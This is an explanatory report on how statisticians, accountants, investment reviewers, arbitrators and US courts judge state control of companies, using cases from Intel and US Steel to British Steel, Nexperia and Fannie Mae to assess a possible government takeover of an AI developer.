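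*Starrett Housing v. Iran* (1983) concerned an American company that was building apartments in Tehran through an Iranian subsidiary. After most of its American staff left, the housing ministry appointed a temporary manager. The tribunal found that Iran had taken Starrett's property rights by the end of January 1980, around the time of the appointment, even though Starrett formally kept them. Iran replied that it had invited Starrett to come back and finish the project, but the tribunal rejected this argument because Starrett would not have been free to choose its own managers, supervisors and subcontractors. The tribunal treated the strikes and disorder of the revolution as risks that a foreign investor had to bear, rather than as a taking.

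In *Tippetts v. TAMS-AFFA* (1984), an American engineering firm owned half of a partnership that was working on Tehran's new airport. Iran appointed a temporary manager in July 1979. At first he made decisions and signed cheques without consulting the firm, but cooperation later improved and the firm regained a role. After the seizure of the American embassy in November, the firm's representative left Iran and the partnership stopped answering the firm's letters. The tribunal found that the firm had lost its property by 1 March 1980, roughly seven months after the manager's appointment.

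The tribunal explained in *Tippetts* that government control is not automatically a taking, but becomes one when the owner has lost fundamental rights of ownership and the loss is "not merely ephemeral". The effect on the owner matters more than the government's intentions, and the practical impact of the measures matters more than their legal form. A government would therefore gain little by calling its takeover of an AI developer a partnership.

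### When a company is part of the government

The US Constitution limits the government but generally not private companies. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation*, the Supreme Court had to decide whether those limits applied to Amtrak, the national passenger railway. Michael Lebron, an artist, had arranged to rent a billboard in New York's Pennsylvania Station. Amtrak rejected his display, which attacked the politics of the Coors brewing family, and he sued, alleging a violation of his right to free speech.

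The law that created Amtrak stated that it was not a government agency. In 1995 the Court held that Congress could not settle Amtrak's constitutional status with such a statement. A corporation is part of the government for the purpose of free speech rights if the government:

1. created it by a special law;
2. did so to further governmental objectives;
3. kept permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

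Amtrak met all three conditions, and the president appointed six of its nine directors. The Court again found Amtrak to be governmental in 2015, in a dispute over Amtrak's power to help set railway standards. This time the Court also considered how closely Congress and the executive supervised the railway.

These conditions are better suited to recognising an AI company that the government creates, as it created Amtrak, than the takeover of an existing developer. OpenAI and Anthropic were formed under ordinary company law. Even if the government bought all their shares and replaced both boards, it would not have created either company by special law. A court might extend the principle in *Lebron* to such a case, but the holding does not cover it.

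### One company under the five tests

Suppose a government negotiates a 15% stake in an AI developer, with one vote per share and the right to appoint two of nine directors. Private shareholders elect the other seven. The government also buys 60% of the developer's output, and a contract lets it veto any model release. The government can be European, American or foreign to the company, as each test requires.

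**A statistician would probably call the company private.** The state is far from a majority of the votes and three seats short of a majority on the board. It is the largest customer, but 40% of output goes to others. The veto is harder to assess because it applies to every release, not only in emergencies. It could become evidence of control if the company planned its research around what the state would approve. Several indicators can together amount to control, so another statistician could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

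**An accountant would not treat the company as a subsidiary of the state.** The state gets a return from its shares, but it can't direct research, training or spending, and blocking a release doesn't let it choose what the company releases instead. The two directors and the large purchases could give the state what accountants call significant influence. In that case, it would record its share of the company's profits without combining the company's accounts with its own.

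**American reviewers would probably find control** if the government were foreign. The release veto makes the case look more like the example of the 9% investor who can block important decisions. Releases are very likely important decisions, because they determine which products a developer sells and which contracts it can fulfil. Without the veto, the case would look much like the example of a 13% stake with one of seven directors, where control is absent.

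**Arbitrators would find no expropriation.** The private owners still choose most of the board, run the business and receive dividends. They also agreed to the veto, whereas a government imposes an expropriation on the owners.

**An American court would treat the company as private.** The government did not create it by special law and appoints only two directors. The government's use of its veto would still be a government act, which a customer or the company might challenge under the Constitution, but it would not make the company part of the government.

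| Test | Verdict | Deciding fact | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| National statistics | Probably private | No majority, and other customers remain | Using the veto to shape general policy |
| Accounting | Not a subsidiary | The state can't direct the main activities | Gaining a majority of the board |
| Foreign investment review | Probably controlled | Veto over an important matter | Giving up the veto |
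| Investment treaties | No taking | The owners still run the business | Imposing a veto and blocking every release |
| *Lebron* | Private | Ordinary charter and two of nine directors | A special law and a permanent board majority |

The government's authority over the company also falls well short of being dominant and largely exclusive. The government can block a release, but the board and executives can make the other nine management decisions without it. The company counts as controlled under only one test, which regulators designed to catch influence at an early stage.

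If the same negotiated deal let the government appoint five of the nine directors, statisticians would find control immediately, and accountants very probably would too. Foreign investment reviewers would have even less doubt. Arbitrators would still find no taking, because the owners had sold these rights willingly, and the *Lebron* conditions would still not be met. Yet the government could now dismiss the chief executive. A finding that the state did not expropriate the company, or that the company is legally private, is therefore poor evidence that its managers are independent of the state.

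### Powers held and powers used

The foreign investment rules and IFRS 10 both test what the state is able to do, so it doesn't matter whether the release veto goes unused for years or the government blocks one model after another. Under the foreign investment rules, the state has control as soon as it holds the veto, while IFRS 10 still requires a power to direct the company's activities. The *Lebron* conditions also concern the authority to appoint directors, whether or not those directors ever follow instructions from the White House.

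Statisticians and arbitrators give more weight to whether a power has been used. An unused golden share may not affect a company's classification, but its first serious use may change that immediately. In a treaty claim, the owner has to show an actual loss. If a government imposed a veto and blocked releases for years, the developer could be left with only obsolete models to sell, and its owners might then be able to show that they had lost the substance of their business.

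An unused right to appoint most of the board should count for more in judging a takeover than an unused veto over releases, because executives who know the government can replace them have reason to comply without being told. Evidence that the government has used its power is most useful when its formal rights are unclear, or when employees and investors might reverse a decision, as they did at OpenAI in 2023.

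### Temporary control

Accounting rules set no minimum period for control. A parent includes a subsidiary in its accounts from the day it gains control until the day it loses it, as Moore Global's *IFRS 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* explains. International standards once exempted subsidiaries that a parent intended to hold only briefly, but the standard-setters removed the exemption in 2004. The definition of control used in American foreign investment reviews has no minimum period either.

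Statisticians also recognise control without a waiting period, and sometimes after the government's rights have ended. If a government chose the first board but has no say over later appointments, under ESA 2010 the company stays in the public sector until the government's appointees no longer form a majority. A state could therefore give up its right to appoint directors and still control the company through those it has already appointed.

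In treaty cases, arbitrators consider both how long an interference lasted and how severe it was. In *Wena Hotels v. Egypt* (2000), they found an expropriation after an Egyptian state company had seized two hotels and kept the owner out for nearly a year. In *S.D. Myers v. Canada*, decided the same year, Canada had disrupted an American waste company's plans by closing its border to exports of a type of toxic waste for more than a year. The arbitrators found no expropriation, partly because the closure was temporary. The results differed despite the similar periods because Canada had not taken over the company's management or property.

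Permanence matters most in American constitutional law. In *Lebron*, the Supreme Court distinguished Amtrak from Conrail, a freight railway that the government had helped to rescue in the 1970s. The government could appoint a majority of directors at both, but at Conrail it could do so only while the railway owed it enough money, which made its position closer to that of a creditor protecting a loan.

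A federal appeals court applied this reasoning to the mortgage company Fannie Mae in *Herron v. Fannie Mae* (2017). In September 2008 the government had placed Fannie Mae in conservatorship, a legal status in which a government-appointed body runs a company in place of its board and shareholders. The conservatorship still had no end date nearly nine years later, but the court held that Fannie Mae had not become part of the government, because a conservatorship is meant to restore the company and the control is not permanent.

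The ruling settles what rights people have against Fannie Mae, but it does not show that private managers were in charge during those years. *Tippetts* has a similar limit. The tribunal needed several months of events to decide that the American partner had lost its property, and by then an Iranian official had been making decisions in the partner's place. If a government installs a manager at an AI developer, outsiders can establish who is running the company well before a court can say whether the owners have lost it permanently.

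## Government shares, board seats and vetoes

A government that buys into a company usually signs an agreement, so outsiders can often work out what the state could do there without waiting for a court or a statistician. News reports tend to lead with the percentage the state owns, which can be a poor guide. It is better to ask four questions, in this order:

1. How many votes does the holding carry, as a share of all the votes?
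2. Who appoints the directors, and how many can the state choose?
3. Which decisions can the state veto?
4. Does the state have to vote as the board recommends?

A government with 30% of the votes has little say over management if someone else appoints the board. A government with no directors may still be able to keep a factory open, for example by vetoing its closure. If a government has promised to vote its shares with the board, those shares strengthen management even when the government disagrees with it.

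### Counting shares and votes

The state's percentage depends on whether it buys existing shares or receives new ones. Suppose a company has 100 shares. If the state buys 10 of them from investors, it owns 10%. If the company instead creates 10 new shares for the state, there are 110 in all and the state owns 10/110, or 9.1%. The earlier investors still have their 100 shares, but their stake falls to 90.9% of the company, which investors call dilution.

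To give the state a fraction *f* of a company that has *N* shares, the company must create

*n* = *fN* / (1 − *f*)

new shares. A 5% stake takes about 5.3 new shares for every 100 existing ones. A 50% stake takes 100, which halves everybody else's percentage.

A state's share of the votes can differ from its share of the company because some shares carry more than one vote. Suppose 80 of a company's 100 shares carry one vote each, while the founders' 20 shares carry ten each. That makes 80 + 200 = 280 votes. A state that buys 40 of the one-vote shares owns 40% of the company but casts only 40/280, or 14.3%, of the votes. Even if it bought all 80, it would have only 28.6% of the votes, and the founders could outvote it.

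Fifteen of the founders' ten-vote shares would be a much better purchase, since they carry 150 votes, or 53.6% of the total, for 15% of the company. But many company charters convert such shares to one-vote shares when a founder sells them to an outsider, which would leave the state with 15 of 145 votes, about 10%. As long as Alphabet's founders keep their majority of the votes, no government could outvote them by buying ordinary shares on the market.

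### Intel: a tenth of the shares, pledged to the board

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. A few days earlier, President Trump had called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. Trump said he then suggested to Tan that Intel give the government 10%, and that Tan agreed, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

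The government paid largely with money it had already promised. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the company's notice to investors, describes payments of $8.9 billion. The Commerce Department brought forward $5.7 billion in grants, and the other $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, an existing government chip programme. In return, Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million new shares. About 275 million were due when the deal closed, and the other 159 million were to stay in escrow until Intel received the matching Secure Enclave payments. Intel's press release put the full stake at 9.9% of the company.

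The US government's stake in Intel carries ordinary votes, but it comes with no board seat and no special rights to information. As Intel summarised it for investors, the agreement lists no decisions that need the government's consent, and it requires the Commerce Department to vote for the board's nominees and proposals and against any that the board does not recommend.

The department may vote as it likes on a proposal that would:

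- breach the agreement or its warrants;
- end or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government;
- seriously hinder Intel from meeting its obligations under the deal.

The government also doesn't have to vote in a way that would break the law. The exception for its relationship with Intel is fairly broad, and might cover a plan by Intel to stop supplying the armed forces. But the exception only frees the government to cast about a tenth of the votes as it chooses, and it could still lose. On everything else, Intel's directors already have those votes on their side in any contest with rebellious shareholders. Intel warned its other investors that the arrangement would reduce their influence.

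The government has no veto over a sale of Intel's foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, but its warrants can make a sale very expensive. They let the government buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each, but only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of the foundry. They expire five years after the deal closed. In August 2026, when Intel sold new shares at $95, using the warrants would have saved the government $75 a share, or about $18 billion in total, at the expense of the other shareholders.

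The government's rights seem to have changed little since. As the deal required, Intel (2025) registered the government's securities for possible resale in September 2025. The government could not sell them for a year after the deal closed. It can now sell shares that have left escrow, but only through broadly syndicated offerings, in which a group of banks finds many buyers. Its percentage stake has probably fallen. Boardroom Alpha's *Intel Corp — Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records that Intel's August 2026 offering, including the underwriters' extra allotment, totalled about 242 million shares. Unless the government bought some of them, the offering alone would have cut a 9.9% stake to roughly 9.4%.

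The government has made a great deal of money on its investment in Intel. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* valued the holding at roughly $41 billion in autumn 2026, down from a peak of $61 billion. The gains did not give Washington a say in what Intel makes or whom it employs.

### US Steel: one share and a list of vetoes

The government's position at US Steel is almost the reverse. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025, the government received a single golden share. The share is not transferable, pays no dividends and carries no general voting rights, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). Nippon Steel's American subsidiary owns the company outright. Judged only by shares or votes, the state would therefore appear to have almost no influence.

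The golden share gives the government one independent director, according to S&P Global. More importantly, US Steel needs written consent for a range of decisions. Fortune (2025) and Newsio (2025) reported that these include:

- moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, changing the company's name or reincorporating it abroad;
- closing factories, or moving production or jobs out of the United States;
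- cutting employees' base salaries, through 2030;
- reducing, waiving or delaying $10.8 billion of planned investment;
- buying an American business that competes with US Steel or its suppliers.

The company's charter, quoted in Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy*, names Trump personally and requires his written consent, or that of someone he designates, while he is president. At other times the Treasury and Commerce departments decide. In a November 2025 letter, Trump delegated his powers under the charter to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, and used his right to appoint the director. The delegation put Kimmitt in charge of routine consent decisions, but Trump kept the share.

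Some of these vetoes come close to a power to direct, because a veto over stopping something works like an order to continue. If US Steel needs the government's consent to close a plant, the government can keep the plant open. If the company needs consent to delay its investment programme, the government can make it spend the money on schedule. Vetoes over new projects only let the government block them. The government still can't choose a new course for US Steel, such as a different product or a plant in a different state, because it can only hold the company to what it already does or has promised.

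The same distinction would apply to a golden share in an AI developer. A government that could veto the ending of contracts could make the company keep serving the army, even though the share gave it no right to order anything. The Chinese state holds special shares in some technology companies, and their terms are worth checking for both kinds of veto.

The golden share in US Steel lets the government restrict the company's budget and closures and fill one board seat. It doesn't let the government choose the chief executive or a majority of the board, so Nippon Steel still has the strongest claim to be running the company.

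### The talk of a public stake in OpenAI

As far as public accounts show, no frontier AI developer had a comparable agreement in early December 2026. On 5 June, Trump had told reporters that a public stake in the AI giants would be "a partnership with the American public" and would make people rich. Axios' *Trump* (2026) added that supporters in the industry were discussing stakes of 1% to 5%. Later that month, Hale's *'It would make 'em rich'* (2026) reported that Trump was exploring state investments in AI firms. His public remarks were about the money, and he did not say whether the shares would carry voting rights.

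In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the US government a 5% stake. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the conversations were very preliminary (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). OpenAI wanted other developers to hand over similar stakes, but Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would take part. The shares might go into a public wealth fund, an idea OpenAI had set out in an April policy paper.

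A 5% stake was worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). By November, investors were investing at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), which would make the same stake worth $62.5 billion.

OpenAI's structure matters more for control than its valuation. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors, so a 5% holder of ordinary shares would elect none of them, and no published terms would give the government a director or a veto. Based on what is known, the offer would give the public a financial interest without changing who makes any of the ten management decisions.

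In October, an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, still described OpenAI's fund as a proposal. CBS News wrote in late 2026 that the government had stakes in 41 companies, by the Cato Institute's count, but none of the examples it named was a frontier AI developer. By then Trump had turned his attention to the chipmaker Nvidia, and the White House had put pressure on Nvidia's board over its chief executive. Trump said on 23 November that he would have "loved" to take a stake but worried about legal problems such as accusations of insider trading.

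In October, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares, subject to shareholder approval, to a public benefit fund that the company would own. The board could add 2% for each 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). The government would have no claim on the fund, so headlines about "public" stakes can refer to shares that no public body holds.

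### Half of every class: the Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders's plan goes much further and, unlike the other proposals, has a full legal text. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, would tax AI companies in shares instead of money. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or large AI models. Each would have to issue new shares until the Treasury held 50% of the company, even if its charter forbade this. A company with 100 shares, for example, would have to issue 100 new ones.

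The state's percentage would not shrink if the company later issued more shares. If the company gave 20 new shares to its staff, the state's 100 shares would be 45.5% of the new total of 220. The bill would require the company to issue another 20 to the Treasury, which would then hold 120 of 240, or 50%.

Founders couldn't protect themselves with ten-vote shares either, because the Treasury would receive half of every class. In the example with 80 one-vote shares and 20 ten-vote shares, it would get another 80 one-vote shares and 20 ten-vote shares, giving it 280 of 560 votes. Read literally, the bill would make Anthropic issue the Treasury a duplicate of the single share held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the state and the trust might have to agree on most of the directors. At OpenAI, the effect would depend largely on whether the foundation's right to appoint directors belongs to a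 class of stock, because the bill takes only equity.

Companies with non-AI businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business, and the tax would then apply only to the AI business. Alphabet would presumably have to split its AI work from its search engine, and SpaceX would have to split xAI from its rocket business. The separated companies could not share directors or officers with their former parents, which would also settle who supervises each AI unit.

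A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI, within the Treasury, would cast all the state's votes. The president would appoint its seven members to five-year terms, with the Senate's consent, from lists supplied by congressional leaders. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate competing companies. It also lets the commission's directors put aims such as public safety and worker welfare ahead of profit.

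In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, published by his Senate office, Sanders promised equal representation on each board. The bill instead requires the commission to fill as many seats as its shares can win, which could be all of them. At many companies, the candidates with the most votes win the seats, and some small shareholders never vote. If the commission casts all 100 of its votes and private shareholders cast only 95 of their 100, the commission's candidates win every seat up for election.

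With equal representation on the board, the state could block decisions but not impose its own. Its authority would be largely exclusive but not dominant. With a majority, which depends on a few uncast votes, it could replace the chief executive, and its authority would be dominant too.

Forecasters could miss such a takeover, because a 50% holding falls just short of Nathan Young's ownership test for "hard" nationalisation. A company that underpaid the tax would meet the test, though, because the bill calculates the penalty from a 60% holding.

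The $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office's announcement, refers to the estimated value of the shares. The bill was still far from becoming law in early December. As of mid-August, BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) listed one sponsor and no action since the Senate sent the bill to its Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. On 2 December Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech, and The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* mentioned his ownership plan only as legislation he had introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will control the next one, but Sanders would have to reintroduce the bill, and Trump could veto it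 if it passed.

| Arrangement | State's votes | Directors | Vetoes | Must vote with the board? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel stake | About 10% at the start | None | None listed | Yes, with exceptions |
| US Steel golden share | No general vote | One | Closures, delayed investment and others | Has no general vote to cast |
| Reported OpenAI offer | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
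| Sanders bill | 50% | As many as the votes can win | Can block shareholder decisions that need a majority | No |

### When the shareholder is also the regulator

These terms may understate the state's influence, because an ordinary shareholder can't also change the law, hold back a licence or delay a product. Intel warned in its notice to investors that the government's shares, together with its power over laws and regulations, might substantially limit the company's ability to make deals that would benefit other shareholders. The agreement binds only the Commerce Department, and no other agency or branch of government promised to leave the deal alone. The department can also amend the terms by itself to comply with later changes in federal law, so a future Congress might be able to make a passive stake more active.

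Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, compared the government to a referee with a stake in the teams. A regulator might favour the companies it partly owns over their competitors. Whether to release a model is one of the most important management decisions at an AI developer, and Axios pointed out that a government with 5% of OpenAI would have a vested interest when it considered limiting a release.

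Supporters of public stakes can reply that the shares need not carry votes. This is a good reply on managerial control, because a holder of non-voting shares can't elect a director or help to block a merger. Buying the shares also wouldn't let a regulator demand anything it couldn't demand already. Trump called for Tan's resignation before the government had its Intel stake. OpenAI's offer became public only days after Washington had delayed its GPT-5.6 model, according to Tom's Hardware, and the government owned no part of OpenAI then.

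Non-voting shares do much less to address the conflict of interest. They rise and fall in value like any others, so the government would still profit from a successful release. If it held equal stakes in all the developers, as OpenAI hoped, it would have less reason to favour one of them but more reason to let all of them sell their models. That could make it a weaker regulator, which is a serious objection to the policy but little evidence that the state is running the companies.

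How a government obtained its shares can be better evidence of its control than the rights attached to them. Intel gave the US government about a tenth of the company, largely for money it already expected to receive, days after President Trump had publicly demanded the removal of its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan. Tan kept his job, but a company that gives up shares under pressure may also give way on products or staff, even if the government has no voting rights.

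## Government-appointed managers without ownership

A government can take over the management of a company while private owners keep the shares, the opposite of what the United States did at Intel. To do this it needs a legal instrument that can override the owners, such as a statute, a court order or a presidential order. British Steel, the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, two American mortgage companies and the American steel mills of 1952 all came under such an instrument. In two of these cases it is debatable whether the government ended up in charge.

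### British Steel: fifteen months under instruction

British Steel operates the last two working blast furnaces in the United Kingdom, at Scunthorpe in northern England. Jingye, a Chinese industrial group, bought the company in 2020 and owned all of it. In March 2025 Jingye turned down £500 million from the government towards cleaner furnaces, reported losses of £700,000 a day and began consulting staff on closing the blast furnaces. Officials then learned that stocks of raw materials would fall to the minimum level within a few days, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026). A blast furnace that cools too far is costly and complicated to restart. Parliament met and passed an emergency law on Saturday 12 April.

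The UK's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* lets the business secretary direct a steel company and its directors. He must first name particular assets in England that the company has stopped using, or may stop using, and conclude that the public interest requires their use. A direction may require the company to sign contracts, appoint officers, make payments or exercise "a function of management" in a particular way.

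If the company disobeys, or the minister sees a risk that it will, he can act in its place. He may enter the site by force and do anything the company or its directors could have done to keep the assets in safe use. The law treats his acts as the company's own. A director who ignores a direction without reasonable excuse faces up to two years in prison, and a parent company commits an offence if it deliberately obstructs a direction.

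These powers go well beyond a veto, because the minister can choose what the company does. He can use them only to keep the named assets in continued and safe use, so he could not have used them to start an unrelated business. In practice this limit was weak, because keeping the furnaces lit takes ore, energy, wages and maintenance, and the rest of the Scunthorpe site depends on what they produce. The minister therefore had a reason to deal with most of the company.

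From 12 April, Jingye's representatives could not enter the site or access the company's accounts. British Steel announced an interim chief executive and a chief commercial officer two days later. Officials from the business department and advisers from the accounting firm EY moved in. By the end of January 2026 the department had issued 17 written instructions on the furnaces, safety, staff and funding.

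The new managers ran the plant subject to government instructions. A steering committee of officials and advisers met every fortnight to make financial and operational decisions. The Treasury approved each transfer of money separately, and the department then instructed British Steel to accept it. The National Audit Office put the cost of the intervention at £377 million by the end of January.

Officials deny that this was a takeover. David Bickerton, the senior official responsible for steel, told the UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee in June 2026 that "we did not take control of the company" and described the minister's power to give instructions as relatively limited. Charlotte Brumpton-Childs of the GMB union told the same hearing that the government was paying for the company and running its daily operations.

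Her account fits the facts better. Jingye and the government disagreed about whether to keep the furnaces lit, and the government prevailed. Bickerton himself said that Jingye then had no input into running the company, although the department repeatedly asked for its views. British Steel also depended on money that the Treasury could refuse.

Brumpton-Childs pointed out, however, that if ministers wanted to find a private partner eventually, they could not commit that future owner to a particular type of furnace, so long-term plans had to wait. An AI developer could not wait for long, because it commits to computing power years ahead. A government with similar powers would soon have to decide whether the "continued and safe use" of a data centre included training the next model.

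Jingye still owned every share and could bargain with the government, but it could not manage the business in the meantime. It received notice when British Steel accepted government money, could negotiate a sale, and could hope for compensation under a scheme that the Act allowed ministers to create. Bickerton said the simplest way to end the arrangement would have been for Jingye to promise to run the company properly.

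In June 2025 the Office for National Statistics classified British Steel as a public corporation, even though its ownership had not changed. The classification applied from 12 April, the day the Act became law, and the ONS expected it to add about £0.6 billion to public sector net debt.

After talks with Jingye failed, Parliament passed a second law, the Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act. It received royal assent on 15 July 2026, and ownership passed to the state the next day, according to Outlook India's *Why Britain's Steel Nationalisation Is Triggering A Diplomatic Row With China*. A minister told the House of Commons that the transfer had to happen outside working hours, partly to keep operations running smoothly (reproduced in Westminster Brief's *British Steel*, 2026).

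Jingye demanded compensation, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese company demands compensation from UK over British Steel nationalisation* (2026). The business secretary, Peter Kyle, said that an independent assessor would decide and might award nothing, according to NDTV's *UK Nationalises British Steel, Takes Control From China's Jingye*.

Allan Bell, the interim chief executive, was still in his post on the day of the transfer. LBC's *British Steel taken into public ownership to 'protect the UK’s national interest'* reported that the government installed a new team of non-executive directors. But for the people running the furnaces, the larger change had come fifteen months earlier. A forecaster who used headlines about nationalisation to date the management takeover would have got the year wrong.

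### Nexperia: a minister's veto and a court's managers

Nexperia makes chips for cars and consumer electronics. It is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen but belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, whose founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Nexperia's chief executive. In the autumn of 2025, a Dutch minister and a Dutch court intervened within days of each other, and the two interventions are easy to mistake for one.

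On 30 September the minister of economic affairs, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law for securing essential supplies in an emergency. For a year, Nexperia would need his approval to change its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff, and he could block or reverse decisions he considered harmful. He feared that critical knowledge and production facilities would leave Europe, according to IO+'s *Dutch court orders investigation over Nexperia's conduct* (2026).

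The Dutch government's order gave it something closer to a very wide veto over Nexperia than to control. The minister did not appoint a manager or tell the company which chips to make, and ordinary production could continue. The government nevertheless said it had effectively seized control of the company, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*.

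The Enterprise Chamber, the company-law division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, went further. It can intervene when it has good reason to doubt a company's management, and Nexperia's own executives had asked it to. They alleged that Zhang had acted against the company's interests, for example by placing large orders with another company he owned.

In the first week of October, the chamber suspended Zhang and appointed an outside director, Guido Dierick, who had the deciding vote. It also put almost all of Nexperia's shares under an independent administrator, who could vote them in Wingtech's place. In February 2026, Dierick and three executives were leading the company, with Stefan Tilger as interim chief executive, according to Evertiq's *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia governance* (2026).

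Only the court's intervention amounted to managing Nexperia. When Karremans suspended his order in November 2025 as a show of goodwill, the same people continued to run the company because the court's measures remained in force.

It is less clear that the government had taken over. A court is part of the state, and the chamber shared some of the ministry's concerns. In its February ruling, it objected that Nexperia had stopped honouring agreements with the ministry. But company insiders had brought the case, and the people the court appointed had to act in Nexperia's interests and did not answer to the minister. This evidence suggests that Wingtech lost managerial control but the Dutch government did not gain it. That judgement would change if there were proof that the minister had chosen Dierick or was giving him instructions.

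Wingtech kept its financial interest in Nexperia and could fight the measures in court, but it could not use its votes to bring Zhang back. The court-appointed managers had a legal claim to run the whole group but in practice ran only part of it. Beijing temporarily blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. The Chinese unit complained that headquarters had interrupted its supply of wafers, the silicon discs it needs to make finished chips, and headquarters said the unit was ignoring its instructions. A government that took over an AI developer with offices or data centres abroad could have the same difficulty controlling them.

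In February 2026 the chamber ordered an investigation into possible mismanagement. In July the Chinese and Dutch governments agreed to support talks between the companies, as Wang reported in *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss* (2026). Wingtech then persuaded a Chinese court to freeze assets worth about $300 million, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle* (2026).

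In November the Enterprise Chamber imposed new restrictions on Wingtech's dealings with Nexperia and its managers (Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026)). The court-appointed officials also planned to ask investors about buying a majority or minority stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). The court's measures, by then more than thirteen months old, are still legally temporary, but selling a majority stake would make Wingtech's loss of control permanent.

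### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: every power in one agency

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from American lenders, package them into securities and guarantee investors against default. Congress created both companies, but by 2008 private shareholders owned them. That July, as mortgage losses mounted, Congress passed the Housing and Economic Recovery Act. The law created a regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, and allowed it to place either company in conservatorship. On 6 September the agency placed both in conservatorship with the consent of their boards.

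By law, the conservator takes over all the powers of the company's shareholders, directors and officers as soon as it is appointed. The British minister had to name assets and issue directions, and could act only to keep those assets in safe use. The American agency needed no directions because it had legally taken the managers' place. The law also bars courts from restraining the conservator while it stays within its powers.

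The agency at once replaced Daniel Mudd with Herbert Allison as chief executive of Fannie Mae, and Richard Syron with David Moffett at Freddie Mac. It then appointed new boards and delegated most of the daily business to them, because its few hundred staff could not run companies that backed trillions of dollars of mortgages. But the new directors owed their duties to the agency, as conservator, rather than to the shareholders, and they needed its approval for important decisions.

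The agency continued to give orders throughout the years of delegation, although either company might have looked ordinary to a visitor at its headquarters. In 2010 it told both companies to delist their shares from the New York Stock Exchange, and it later published annual scorecards of what it expected them to achieve. In March 2025 its new director, Bill Pulte, removed many of the directors and made himself chairman of both boards. He could do this because the agency had delegated its powers to the boards on terms that let it take them back.

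Shareholders kept their shares and could still sell them, but they could not vote or receive dividends. Their lawsuits had limited success. In 2023 a jury awarded them about $612 million because the agency had breached their contractual rights by agreeing to hand the companies' profits to the Treasury, but the award did not give them back any say in management.

The conservator owned no shares, but the Treasury took a large stake in return for keeping the companies solvent. It received senior preferred stock, which ranks ahead of other shares for payment, and warrants to buy 79.9% of the ordinary shares for almost nothing. The companies drew about $191 billion from the Treasury. Because of this stake, they had to pay it nearly all their profits from 2013, and by 2019 they had paid roughly $300 billion. The conservator would have had the same powers over management if the Treasury had taken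 no stake.

Shareholders argued that a conservator should restore a company to health, not drain its profits. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the law allowed the arrangement because the agency could act in its own interests, and by extension the public's, even if a different course would have been better for the companies. This is unusually strong evidence of dominant authority, since the state could lawfully put its own aims ahead of the companies'. The Court also held that the president could dismiss the agency's director at will, which gave the White House more influence over the companies' management.

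The conservatorship was still in force at the end of 2025, more than seventeen years after it began, although American courts can regard it as temporary, as in *Herron*. The law covers only Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Home Loan Banks, so Congress would have to pass a new one before an agency could place an AI developer in conservatorship.

### The steel mills of 1952: the same managers under new orders

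On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were hours away from a strike over pay. President Truman believed a strike would cut off weapons production, so he ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and operate them. Truman cited no specific statute authorising the seizure and relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief.

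Sawyer told the president of each company to stay on as operating manager for the United States and to follow Sawyer's directions. Unless Sawyer decided otherwise, Truman's order let the existing managers continue to collect and spend money in their companies' names, and let the companies keep paying dividends. It also gave Sawyer the power to set pay and working conditions, which were the subject of the strike.

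Sawyer had almost complete formal control of the mills. He could intervene in any decision, and the executives obeyed him under protest. But he changed very little. The same people ran the mills in the same way, the shareholders kept their boards, and the companies immediately went to court.

A federal judge ruled for the companies at the end of April, but higher courts let the government keep the mills while it appealed. On 3 May the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case and barred Sawyer from changing pay or conditions in the meantime unless the companies and the union agreed. For the last month of the seizure, this order stopped the government from making the management decision it had most wanted to make.

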